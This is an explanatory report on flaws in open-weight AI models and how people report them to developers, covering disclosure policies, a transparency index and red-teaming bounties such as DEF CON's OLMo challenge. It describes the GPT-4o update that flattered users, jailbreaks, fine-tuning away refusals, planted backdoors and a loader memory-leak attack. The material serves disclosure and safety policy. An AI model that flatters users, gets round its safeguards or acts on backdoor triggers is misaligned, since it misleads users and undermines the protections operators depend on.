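# Reporting and fixing flaws in AI models whose weights have been released

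## What counts as a flaw in released weights, and why copies cannot be patched

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass the result on. Most people get the weights from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that hosts and distributes model files. The person or organisation that runs a copy is its operator. Some operators run the original and others run a derivative, a model made from another by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), merging it with a second model, compressing it or converting its files.

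People often find faults in models with released weights, such as invented facts, safety training that a clever prompt defeats, or a setting that breaks an advertised function. They may be able to report a fault through several channels, such as the developer, a bounty platform that pays for valid reports, the operator of a model hub, a public database or a regulator. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, a report can lead to a correction for every user at once. When the weights are open, the developer does not control the copies people are using, so it is much less clear what a report can change, and some people running those copies would rather keep the fault.

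### What a download contains

A typical download is gpt-oss-120b, a text model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its Hugging Face file list has 15 files of parameters, each between 4 and 5 gigabytes. The other files a user needs are small. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. The chat template, about 17 kilobytes, turns a conversation into a single run of tokens for the model to continue, with special markers to show where each speaker starts and stops. Models trained on different markers need different templates, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide warns that models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Configuration files hold the shape of the network and the settings for generating text, and one of them, 177 bytes long, lists the tokens at which the model should stop.

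To run a released model, an operator chooses a loader and an application. The loader is the software that reads the model file and does the computation. The application is built around the loader and might be a chat window, a customer-service tool or a coding agent.

A flaw can be in the parameters themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to training. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. GPT-4o's weights were never public, but a developer can make the same mistake with a model whose weights it is about to release.

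A released model can fail because of the files that accompany its weights, even when the weights haven't changed. On OpenAI's hub page for gpt-oss-120b, a user asked the model for the weather in San Francisco and Japan. The model planned two calls to the weather tool in its reasoning text but made only one. Another user traced the failure to a change in the repository and found that reverting to the earlier version restored both calls. On OpenAI's page for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, a user proposed deleting an output channel that the chat template offered even when a request involved no tools. By that user's measurements, the deletion raised accuracy on one part of a tool-calling benchmark from 3.1% to 36.7%. One score fell, from 99.9% to 93.8%, on a test that counts attempts to answer as errors.

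One example of a flaw in the loader is in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Red Hat's advisory (a public notice of a flaw), *CVE-2026-7482*, describes an attacker who sends an Ollama server a specially made model file. The file declares more data than it holds, so the loader reads past the end into neighbouring memory, which may contain passwords for other services or users' conversations. The attacker can then have the server upload the resulting model, including the leaked memory, to a registry that the attacker controls. The bug does not depend on how any particular model behaves. The Hacker News (2026) reported that more than 300,000 servers were probably affected.

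Who can repair a flaw depends largely on where it is. A loader's makers can release a new version, and anyone who can edit a text file can correct a template, but a flaw in the parameters may need retraining. Outsiders can't always tell where a flaw is. In the weather case, one user guessed that OpenAI had never trained the model to stop properly after several tool calls, and that the changed setting was there to hide this. If so, the visible fault in the settings file was masking one in the parameters. Two other users reversed the setting and got their parallel calls back, along with what looked like hallucinated text and runaway outputs.

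### Flaws, vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents

The term "flaw" comes from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), which defines it as any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent is the model's stated purpose, and scope is the boundary of its intended operation, including its known limitations.

The term "flaw" covers problems that "vulnerability" leaves out. The CVE programme, the worldwide catalogue that gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier, reserves "vulnerability" for weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. That includes the Ollama bug but not a chatbot's flattery, which is still a flaw because OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave discourages it. *The Missing Section of LLM Model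 Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) also points out a counting problem. A widely used model that correctly refuses 99% of the prompts that would draw a toxic answer still produces toxic text billions of times. If every such prompt were a vulnerability, a company could have to give the public billions of separate reports about one underlying cause.

The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that model weights should almost never receive CVE identifiers. It says a model fooled by a manipulated input is still computing what its parameters specify, much as a database that answers a malicious query is working as designed. NVIDIA places the fault with the application that let the query through, and adds that if all models share a weakness, an identifier for one of them doesn't help anyone fix it. This seems a sensible rule for a catalogue of software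 bugs, but it has a drawback for open weights because it leaves the repair to the operator, who builds or picks the application.

Misuse means using a model for something that the law or the developer's terms forbid. It doesn't require a flaw, since a model that writes persuasive marketing emails as intended will also write persuasive fraudulent ones. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident, for its reporting system, as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A model can have a flaw for years without the flaw causing an incident.

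Longpre and colleagues also define "flaw" more loosely than Cattell and colleagues do, as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit" policy. They include implicit policies, which matters because many developers never write down what their model is for. McGregor and colleagues noticed that a large language model could not be flawed under the stricter definition, because its documentation listed properties and test scores but gave no intent or scope to report against. Including implicit policies prevents developers from avoiding flaw reports by leaving out this information, but it leads to arguments about what a developer implied.

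### Four hard cases

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It is a flaw because the developer intended the model to refuse, but few companies treat it as a vulnerability. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE identifiers and asks people to report them through other channels. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a review of AI vendors' disclosure policies, jailbreaks come up 11 times and only three vendors accept them as eligible. Someone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away without using a jailbreak, so jailbreaks in open-weight models matter mostly to operators who serve the model to other people and want it to keep refusing.

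Suppose a model falsely states that a real, named person has a criminal conviction. Cattell and colleagues stress that everyone expects machine-learning systems to make mistakes, so telling the maker of a spam filter that it missed one email is much less useful than showing them an easy way to get past it. By that standard, one false sentence is an error, and a model that repeats the accusation whenever anyone asks about that person has a flaw. If the person then loses a job because of it, that is an incident. But Cattell and colleagues also allow that some errors are so unacceptable that a single instance counts as a flaw, and a false claim of a conviction might well be one. They leave that decision to case-by-case judgement.

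A hidden backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Even NVIDIA makes an exception for backdoors and accepts that a CVE identifier may be warranted, because the poisoned weight file is a distinct object that people can track. A backdoor still counts as a flaw if the developer planted it deliberately, because the definition takes intent to mean the model's stated purpose.

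Politically slanted answers are the hardest of the four. A consistent slant is a flaw if the developer advertises the model as neutral, but not if the developer set out to build a partisan model and said so. Users may dislike that model, but it behaves as documented. Bias is also hard to prove, because a report may rest on a lopsided choice of prompts and outsiders may be unable to tell. Cattell and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, that a vendor could dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check.

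### Why the copies stay as they are

OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, a model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. It had warned in the model's documentation that attackers could fine-tune the released models to get past their refusals and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI also has no hosted copy to roll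 back, because it does not offer the gpt-oss models through ChatGPT or its paid programming interface.

Casper and colleagues give six reasons why open weights are hard to manage, one of which is that their spread is irreversible. A developer can stop distributing a model, which makes it harder to find, but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. The developer also cannot easily learn who those people are. Nobody monitors use centrally, as a company can when all requests pass through its servers, and researchers struggle to trace where a model has gone or what it does there. This may be as serious as the irreversibility for someone who wants a flaw fixed, because a developer who has a correction has no list of operators to send it to.

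Another reason is that operators can switch off any protection that sits outside the model, such as a safeguard classifier (a separate model that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs). A further reason is that they can fine-tune the model until its trained refusals disappear, and Casper and colleagues hold that with enough data and effort this works on any model. The last reason is that an open model's supply chain often includes many contributors across several countries. Any one of them can introduce a harmful behaviour, and it is hard to establish afterwards who was responsible.

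### Operators who want the fix and operators who do not

Casper and colleagues write about risk in general, and many of the harms that worry them are deliberate. Someone reporting a flaw deals with a more mixed group of people. Those in the gpt-oss-120b discussion wanted their tool calls to work. They tested old versions, compared notes and kept asking OpenAI for a reply. One wrote, "The people demand an update." The flaw harms willing operators like these, and they would install a correction if they heard of one and it did not break something else.

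According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone who runs one of these models doesn't want the safeguards restored, and would take a report that it answers dangerous questions as confirmation that it works.

Operators differ in whether they want the same flaw fixed. A school that offers its pupils a homework helper would want a jailbreak fixed, but someone who wants the forbidden answer would rather keep it. Other flaws harm neither of them, as when a model falsely says that a person with no connection to its use was convicted of a crime. An operator may be indifferent to such a flaw, and will probably leave the copy alone until a customer, a court or a regulator gives them a reason to act.

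### The sceptical argument

These facts support a case against bothering to report flaws in open weights at all:

1. The developer cannot alter the copies that other people hold.
2. A copy that nobody alters keeps its flaw.
3. So a report to the developer does little for the copies in use.
4. A report that becomes public tells attackers about a flaw that those copies still have.

The sceptic concludes that reporting achieves little and may do harm.

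The first premise is true, but developers can still change what they distribute, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b's template and stop settings after release. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* guide explains that its software fetches the latest version of a file unless the user requests a particular one, so an operator who downloads again gets the correction without looking for it. The premise does not apply to flaws in loaders. The Ollama bug, for example, affects versions before 0.17.1, and an operator can fix it by updating the program without changing the model.

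The second premise is true as worded, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that nobody will alter a copy if the developer cannot. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, found several errors in the gpt-oss chat template and corrected them in the versions it redistributes. An operator can also leave the flaw in place and put a safeguard classifier in front of the model.

The third step holds only if the sole purpose of a report is to repair existing copies. A report may instead shape the next model, or correct what people believe about the present one. McGregor and colleagues note that a flaw can call for new documentation even when the model stays the same. In a similar case on OpenAI's hub page, a user complained that the template ended earlier replies with the wrong marker. A maintainer answered that the template was right and the published guide was wrong, and proposed correcting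 the guide.

The fourth premise depends on whether attackers already know of the flaw, whether they need it when they could fine-tune the model instead, and whether operators hear of it in time to protect themselves. All of these replies are strongest when the operator is willing to fix the flaw. An unwilling operator will not download the corrected files and will switch off the classifier.

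## Reporting a flaw to the developer

Reporting a flaw can help even when the developer cannot patch existing copies of the model. But the person who finds the flaw has to work out which of the company's inboxes takes that kind of report, and whether the staff who read it will agree that it is a flaw.

### Private and public routes

Most ways to report a flaw to a developer come from software security. One is a security email address, usually security@ followed by the company's domain, which is read by the staff who handle vulnerabilities. Another is a security.txt file, a short text file that lists where to send reports and which rules apply. It is on the developer's website, not with the weights, so someone who got the model from a hub has to know to look for it. Both routes suit flaws that an attacker could exploit, such as a hidden backdoor, because only the developer sees the report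 at first.

A web form is also private, and it is easier for people who have never reported a vulnerability. It works well for a single bad answer, which the user can paste in, but less well for a pattern, such as a political slant that shows up only over hundreds of prompts.

A public issue tracker is a page, often on GitHub, where anyone can describe a fault in a project or reply to a report. The discussion page on a model hub serves the same purpose and sits alongside the model files. IBM receives reports on its open Granite models through both. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM says that users mainly report bugs in the configuration files, trouble with chat templates, and requests such as support for more languages. Public pages suit faults like these because other users can confirm them and often fix them by editing a file.

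A public post, however, exposes the flaw, the prompts that trigger it and the reporter's account name. Meta allows its own staff who find flaws in other people's code to write to a security address, or to file a bug in the public tracker without the confidential details. An outsider who cannot find a private address can likewise post that a serious flaw exists and ask where to send the details.

Choosing between a private and a public report is harder for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. When a company runs the model itself, a private report protects users because the company can repair the service before attackers learn of the flaw. With open weights, the operators need to act, but they don't learn of a private report until the developer publishes something. For example, the gpt-oss-120b users who got tool calls working again did so by sharing what they had found on the hub page,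 and a private email to OpenAI would not have helped them that day.

Private routes can also come with conditions. OpenAI takes reports of security incidents through an encrypted form and requires people to share the information "unconditionally", which seems to rule out setting a publication deadline or demanding payment.

### Meta's four routes for Llama

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* lists four places to send reports about Llama models: a GitHub tracker for issues with the model, a form for risky outputs, the company's bug bounty for security problems, and an email address for breaches of the policy or unlicensed use. Suppose someone who runs a Llama model notices that it regularly and falsely tells people that a real local councillor has a conviction for fraud.

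On the GitHub tracker, other operators would see the report and could block the councillor's name in their own applications. Meta also forbids operators from hiding known dangers of their AI systems from end users, so an operator who reads the report and doesn't tell users may be breaking the policy. But others can reproduce the flaw only if the report includes the councillor's name and the accusation, and posting it on the tracker would make both public.

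The form for risky outputs is a better fit, because it keeps the accusation out of public view. In May 2026, Meta still directed readers of its Llama documentation to a feedback form for harmful content. But other operators don't learn about the flaw from a report made this way, and Meta does not promise in the policy to reply or to correct the model.

Meta would probably reject the report under its bug bounty program. It wants reports that demonstrate "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, and gives the extraction of training data as an example. An invented conviction doesn't expose private data or breach security. If the model recited the councillor's real home address from its training data, the reporter would have a much stronger case. Most submissions of any kind earn nothing. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company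 received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid for nearly 600.

The bounty works best for faults in Meta's own servers. TechRadar described one that the security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found in late December 2024. Hodkasia could retrieve other people's prompts and the answers to them by changing an identifying number in a request to the Meta AI chatbot. Meta deployed a fix on 24 January 2025 and paid $10,000. The fix protected every user at once, which a correction to Llama's weights could not do.

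The email address for policy breaches is suited to cases where somebody is using Llama to smear the councillor on purpose. That person is breaking the policy's ban on generating defamatory content, and Meta may be able to enforce the licence. This is the only one of the four routes that concerns a particular copy and the person running it, but it doesn't help when the operator is honest and the model is flawed.

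So the councillor's case belongs in the output form, perhaps with a note on the tracker that leaves out the name. In August 2026, Meta still listed all four reporting routes on its developer site, where its newer Muse models now appear ahead of Llama, but the listing doesn't show whether anyone replies to reports.

Copies of a model also carry the developer's contact details, which can go out of date. In one copy of Meta's *Use Policy* that a third party uploaded to Hugging Face, the link to the issue tracker goes through a redirect on workplace.com, the domain of a Meta product for office communication. If that redirect stops working, Meta cannot fix the link in a file that somebody else hosts, though readers can still find the tracker's real address in the text.

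### What 264 vendors accept

Many companies offer no route for reporting flaws. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, a later version of *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for 264 companies' published rules on reporting flaws. They took the companies from nine lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a technology market analysis firm, because companies that merely advertise themselves as "AI" might use very little of it. They searched for each company's policy in security.txt files, on the main bug bounty platforms and through web search engines, and checked the company's own site.

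They found policies for 168 companies and divided the text of each into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. For the 48 companies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, they split the relevant passages into 422 units and coded each by theme. Two of the researchers coded the same 100 units independently. Their agreement was high, at 0.816 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One researcher then coded the rest.

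In the sample, 96 companies (36%) had no public channel for reports. Some of these published a statement about security, but 27% of the sample had neither a channel nor a statement. Of all the companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, about 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Companies that build models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI vulnerabilities and only 8% lacking a channel.

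Even companies whose policies mention AI often exclude reports about how a model behaves. All nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports of it, and nine out of ten accept reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a proprietary model by questioning it, but only 27% accept reports of jailbreaks. One policy accepts reports of invented facts and six exclude them. Companies are most evenly split on harmful or insecure output, which ten accept and 12 exclude. These policies follow the vendors' own interests fairly closely. Model extraction threatens a company's property, but it hardly arises for a developer that has given the weights away. The excluded categories matter most to people using open models.

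These percentages are based on small numbers, and a policy that omits AI does not necessarily exclude it. Piao and colleagues put 115 vendors in a "silent" group, including Cursor, which makes a coding assistant and has patched AI vulnerabilities although its policy doesn't mention them. Eight other vendors refuse to treat AI problems as security bugs but provide a separate form or email address for them, without a reward. Someone reporting a model's false accusation or slant may do better using that form or address than writing to a security team that will close the report as out of scope.

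The study measures what companies publish, not how they treat people who report flaws, and it doesn't separate developers who release weights from those who don't. Piao and colleagues cite one earlier test of how companies respond to reports, in which researchers told several makers of commercial language software about a weakness their products shared. The researchers got little response, and most of the makers did not fix the weakness at the time.

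### Why vendors turn reports away

The most common reason Piao and colleagues found for excluding a problem is that it has no demonstrable effect on security. Other reasons are that the model is behaving as expected, that nobody can reproduce the problem reliably, that the vendor cannot patch it, and that the risk is low enough to accept. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because each one affects only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. In its older criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) also excluded harmful answers that people could already find online.

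Google's point about the user's own session is weak for an operator who offers a model to other people, such as the school with a homework helper, because the operator is responsible for what those people receive.

Reported flaws are much easier to reproduce when the weights are open, because a downloaded file doesn't change between the report and the investigation, as a hosted model can. A reporter can name the exact version, chat template, loader and generation settings, including the random seed. The developer can then run the same test and should get the same or a similar result.

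Vendors object that they cannot patch a model even when they host it, and the objection is stronger for models with open weights. OpenAI, for example, argued that model security issues are a poor fit for bug bounties because they are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

Piao and colleagues accept part of this. They note that a spell-checker will correct the grammar of an abusive letter, and nobody could report that as a bug. They also think current technical methods cannot prevent abuse or invented facts. But they call it a worrying development that vendors sell products that the vendors themselves say they can never fix directly. They compare this to an old habit of software companies, which the security engineer Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

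They recommend that every vendor publish at least an email address and track safety problems through a separate channel, including problems it cannot prevent. When abuse becomes intolerable, the vendor should be ready to stop the user or switch off the feature. An open-weight developer can adopt the separate channel but cannot stop a user who runs a private copy.

A bounty that admits only security bugs would also miss many of the harms that people have complained about. Piao and colleagues examined 319 recorded incidents involving companies in their sample and found that 26% concerned discrimination and toxic content and 15% concerned misinformation. They warn that the database relies on news reports, so it probably overrepresents misinformation incidents and underrepresents quiet security failures.

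The vendors' reasons justify not paying for every jailbreak, but they don't justify refusing the report, because the developer can still use it to test the next version.

### Open-weight developers in the transparency index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives some evidence about open-weight developers. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, using one main model for each. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Five of the models had open weights: IBM's Granite 3.3, AI21's Jamba 1.6, Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

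Indicators 78 to 81 cover a process for disclosing flaws, a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, and separate protocols for reporting security incidents and misuse. To earn the point for either protocol, a company must explain how to submit a report, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it will publish the result. IBM and AI21 received all four points, Meta received one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba received none.

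A company can earn these points by being open about whether it has a policy, even if it has none. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* quotes AI21 as saying it has neither a formal disclosure policy nor a formal safe harbour, and awards both points because the company admitted this. AI21 does give an address for safety reports and commits to acknowledging incidents within 72 hours, which is more useful to someone reporting a flaw than a formal policy with no deadline. It does not publish the results.

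Despite its four points, IBM has described the scope of its disclosure programme inconsistently. It told the index that the programme covers any harmful or unsafe response from the model, if the user was following IBM's terms and not attacking the model. But the programme's written policy, which Stanford CRFM reproduces, covers only exploitable security vulnerabilities in IBM products and rejects findings that do not demonstrate one. A reporter who read only the policy would conclude that a response inventing a criminal conviction was out of scope.

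Even if IBM accepted the councillor's case, its guidelines forbid reporters to include any information that may identify an individual, such as a name. This rule is sensible for ordinary security reports, which might otherwise contain customers' data, but it makes a false statement about a named person almost impossible to report. IBM also accepts reports only for products it still supports, whereas people can keep running an old Granite model for as long as they like.

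IBM has a separate protocol for critical misuse of its open Granite models. Its team tries to respond within 48 hours when use of a model leads to material real-world harm, and senior executives decide what counts as material. The protocol commits IBM to investigate but gives it no new power over the copy of the model that was used.

Meta earned its single point for having a disclosure process. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* bases that point on the bug bounty, where Meta asks researchers for reasonable time to investigate before they publish. As the councillor's case suggests, that process excludes most flaws in how Llama behaves. Meta submitted the report, but it does not mention the four Llama reporting routes and lists user feedback as "Not disclosed".

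DeepSeek's website has a button for reporting vulnerabilities, which leads to a security address. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives no points for it because the researchers found no policy on what happens to a report. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* records that they found nothing at all for Alibaba. Neither company submitted its own transparency report, so a zero means that the researchers found no process described publicly, not that the company said it has none.

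### Safe harbour when the tester owns the copy

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. It matters because testing can look like an attack, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids entering computer systems without authorisation. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't.

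Safe harbours differ in what they protect. Meta authorises security testing of the products it lists, but decides "in its sole discretion" whether a researcher has followed the rules. IBM protects good-faith research into security flaws. The transparency index requires more than either company offers, because the promise must cover AI flaws as well as software vulnerabilities and depend on the researcher's behaviour rather than the company's discretion. Stanford CRFM still gave IBM the point for this requirement. On their published wording, none of the five open-weight developers clearly protects someone who tests a model for bias or invented facts.

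The index is not a reliable guide to which developers offer safe harbour. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral the safe-harbour point because its terms forbid vulnerability testing and so make clear that no protection exists. DeepSeek received zero, although its terms contain a similar ban.

A safe harbour is often less important for researchers who test open weights. DeepSeek forbids people to probe its systems for vulnerabilities without permission, but it released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows any modification. Someone who tests a downloaded copy on their own hardware doesn't touch DeepSeek's servers and needs no account that DeepSeek could close. Granite 3.3 and Qwen 3 have the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and IBM places no restrictions on the behaviour of Granite models that people download. Researchers need protection mainly when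 they check whether the developer's hosted version has the same flaw.

Llama is an exception because its licence comes with a list of forbidden uses, which include creating malicious code and defamatory content. The list does not exempt testing, so a researcher who wants to show that Llama will write malware when asked in a certain way may have to break the policy to get the evidence. Meta might never object, but the researcher has no written assurance of that. Meta could easily solve the problem by adding a sentence to the policy that permits good-faith tests.

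### Developers compared

The table lists what eleven developers of open models offer. The Mistral entries come from the index's report on Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are closed, so they may not describe how the company treats its open models. "None found" means Stanford CRFM's researchers found nothing in 2025. "Unchecked" means the company may or may not have a policy.

| Developer | Channel | Model behaviour in scope? | Payment | Promised response | Safe harbour | Source |
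|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | Issue tracker, output form, bug bounty, licence email | Yes on the tracker and form; the bounty takes privacy and security issues | From $500, through the bounty | None in the Llama policy | Security testing of listed products, at Meta's discretion | Meta |
| Google (Gemma) | Bug bounty and a separate abuse programme; coverage of Gemma unchecked | Jailbreaks excluded | Yes | Unchecked | Unchecked | Piao and colleagues |
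| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Bug bounty, encrypted incident form, hub discussion page | Misinformation excluded from the bounty; gpt-oss not mentioned on the disclosure page | Yes, through the bounty | None on the disclosure page | None on the disclosure page | OpenAI; Piao and colleagues |
| Microsoft | Bug bounty | Partly, including inputs that cause highly unexpected outputs | Yes | Unchecked | Unchecked | Piao and colleagues |
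| IBM (Granite) | HackerOne, GitHub, hub comments | Yes by IBM's answer to the index, no by its written policy | Credit only, apart from a separate Granite bounty | 7 business days | Yes, for security research | Stanford CRFM |
| Mistral | Support address for illegal content | Illegal content | Unchecked | None found | No; terms forbid testing | Stanford CRFM |
| DeepSeek | Security address | None found | None found | None found | No; terms forbid unapproved testing of its systems | Stanford CRFM |
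| Alibaba (Qwen) | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | Stanford CRFM |
| NVIDIA, Ai2, Moonshot | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | – |

The blank row for Alibaba matters most because so many people use its models. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, and that developers had made over 300,000 derivatives of them. Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of how many operators a model has, since one company's automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times. But the gap is large enough that outsiders will probably find the most flaws in Qwen.

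Someone who finds a flaw in a Qwen model can still report it on the public Hugging Face and ModelScope pages where Alibaba distributes the weights, though anyone will be able to read the report. If the model is a derivative, it is worth running the same prompt on Alibaba's original first. If the flaw appears only in the derivative, whoever altered the model introduced it, and Alibaba can't fix it.

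## Bounties and contests run by developers of open models

Most developers exclude reports about how a model behaves from their standing bug bounties, but a few developers of open models have invited and paid for such reports. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, paid people to prove that the documentation for its Open Language Model (OLMo) was wrong. IBM pays for attacks on Granite that get past a safeguard classifier. In August 2025, OpenAI gave prizes for new and serious findings about gpt-oss-20b.

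### A report's path at DEF CON

In August 2024 Ai2 took OLMo to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, for two days of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Ai2 and its partners wrote a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, and participants had to show that the card was wrong or incomplete. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) says the card's claims were intentionally lofty and unachievable. One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by a researcher at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University.

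Participants sent prompts to OLMo, usually through a web page that the security company Dreadnode had built. They collected the prompts and outputs that showed a problem and argued in writing that these contradicted the card. They submitted their reports through Bugcrowd, a bounty platform where they could exchange messages with the judges. The judges came from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing organisation, and sat in the same room, so participants could also argue their case in person. The judges asked whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. They did the quickest checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the report gave one more example of a known kind of failure.

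In two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. During the first day, the organisers began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks at the end of that day.

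This change annoyed one security engineer, who had relied on jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to show general failures instead. His winnings included two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and totaled $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

The number of reports the panel accepted is not given, but the payments limit how many it could have been. The engineer's larger awards left $5,400, enough for 108 reports at $50 each. So the panel paid for at most about 110 of the 200 reports, and probably far fewer.

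The CSET researcher won the prize for the best single submission. Their first report was a jailbreak, which earned a bounty after they added statistics. An organiser then helped them see that the real target was the model card. The card did not mention legal advice, so the researcher asked OLMo to summarise laws that do not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and OLMo invented the contents. The researcher submitted eight prompts with figures for how often each worked. The judges replied that the report was close to earning the higher bounty but needed 20 different prompts, so the researcher wrote 12 more and resubmitted it. Ai2 then added a warning to the card that the model may accidentally give professional advice and does not replace a qualified professional.

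Some of the reported failures depended on how the organisers had connected OLMo to WildGuard, a safeguard classifier. When WildGuard detected something harmful, the system sent the prompt back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and the panel discovered it only while judging. An operator who connected the same two models differently might never see those failures.

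McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers document the whole system, because safety depends on how its parts fit together. They also want a report template, a public list of successful reports and a reputation system, because spot checks had found several reports whose data did not support their arguments. The tool they most wanted would let participants label each output, for example as safe or unsafe. The judges had trouble grading reports in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day the organisers accepted only reports in English. That made the judging manageable but excluded flaws that appear only in other languages.

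### When new documentation is a remedy

The legal-advice report led to a new warning in OLMo's model card, but the existing weights did not change. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning was still worthwhile, citing two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers that relied on cases a chatbot had invented. They say the new text substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will make the same mistake with OLMo, but they have no data on how many operators read the card, so this effect is unproven.

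Still, there is a good argument for treating a correction to the documentation as a remedy. If a flaw is a gap between what a model does and what its developer says it is for, the developer can close the gap by changing either the model or the description. With open weights, changing the description may be the only quick fix. A law firm that reads the warning can choose another model or check every citation. A company that learns its content filter misses 5% of abusive posts rather than 2% can hire more moderators. But the warning reaches only people who look at the model card. Someone who downloaded the model last year may never see it, and the card for a derivative model may leave it out.

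The same definition also makes it easy for a developer to dismiss any flaw by narrowing the model's stated scope. Ai2 had already disclaimed legal advice in another document that the participants did not receive, so the prize-winning report exposed an omission in the card as well as a fault in the model. The new warning, as CSET describes it, is rather general. A law firm reading it would not learn that OLMo will confidently summarise a law that doesn't exist, which was the researcher's most useful finding.

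Documenting a flaw is a remedy when an operator can act on the information. The documentation should name the failure, the affected version and roughly how often the failure happens. Documentation is an evasion if the developer keeps advertising a use it has disclaimed, or describes a fault it could easily repair. For example, a line in the model card about WildGuard's weak refusals would have been a poor substitute for a fixed refusal message. Documentation also does little for people who never chose the model, since a notice that it sometimes invents facts doesn't help a councillor it falsely accuses of fraud.

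McGregor and colleagues describe two ways to write a model's scope. A developer can claim that a model is good for almost everything and rule out uses as people find them unsafe, or it can list the uses it has evidence for and treat all others as unsupported. They expect the best solution to combine the two. Listing supported uses seems harder to abuse, because the developer has to produce evidence before making a claim. They also suggest that a developer who cannot judge reports about a use should consider forbidding it and training the model to refuse. Refusals are important because people will ask a chatbot for legal advice even if its model card rules out that use.

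### Granite tested with its guardrail on

IBM offers up to $100,000 in total for attacks on its Granite models. The bounty platform HackerOne invites the researchers, so someone who finds a flaw while using Granite cannot claim a payment without an invitation. The researchers attack Granite while Granite Guardian, IBM's open safeguard classifier, runs alongside it. IBM tells businesses to deploy Granite with guardrails, and it sees little use in a jailbreak that Guardian would have stopped. HackerOne describes the scope as flaws in the model or the guardrails that could harm the end user or that criminals could exploit.

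A team at IBM Research monitors the reports and uses them to generate synthetic training examples for aligning Granite. A good report can therefore contribute to new weights, which help operators who adopt them.

In its announcement, IBM did not promise to publish the successful attacks, the number of valid reports, or which model versions resist the attacks. An operator with an older Granite model needs that information to decide whether to upgrade. IBM could publish the affected versions and failure rates without publishing the attacks.

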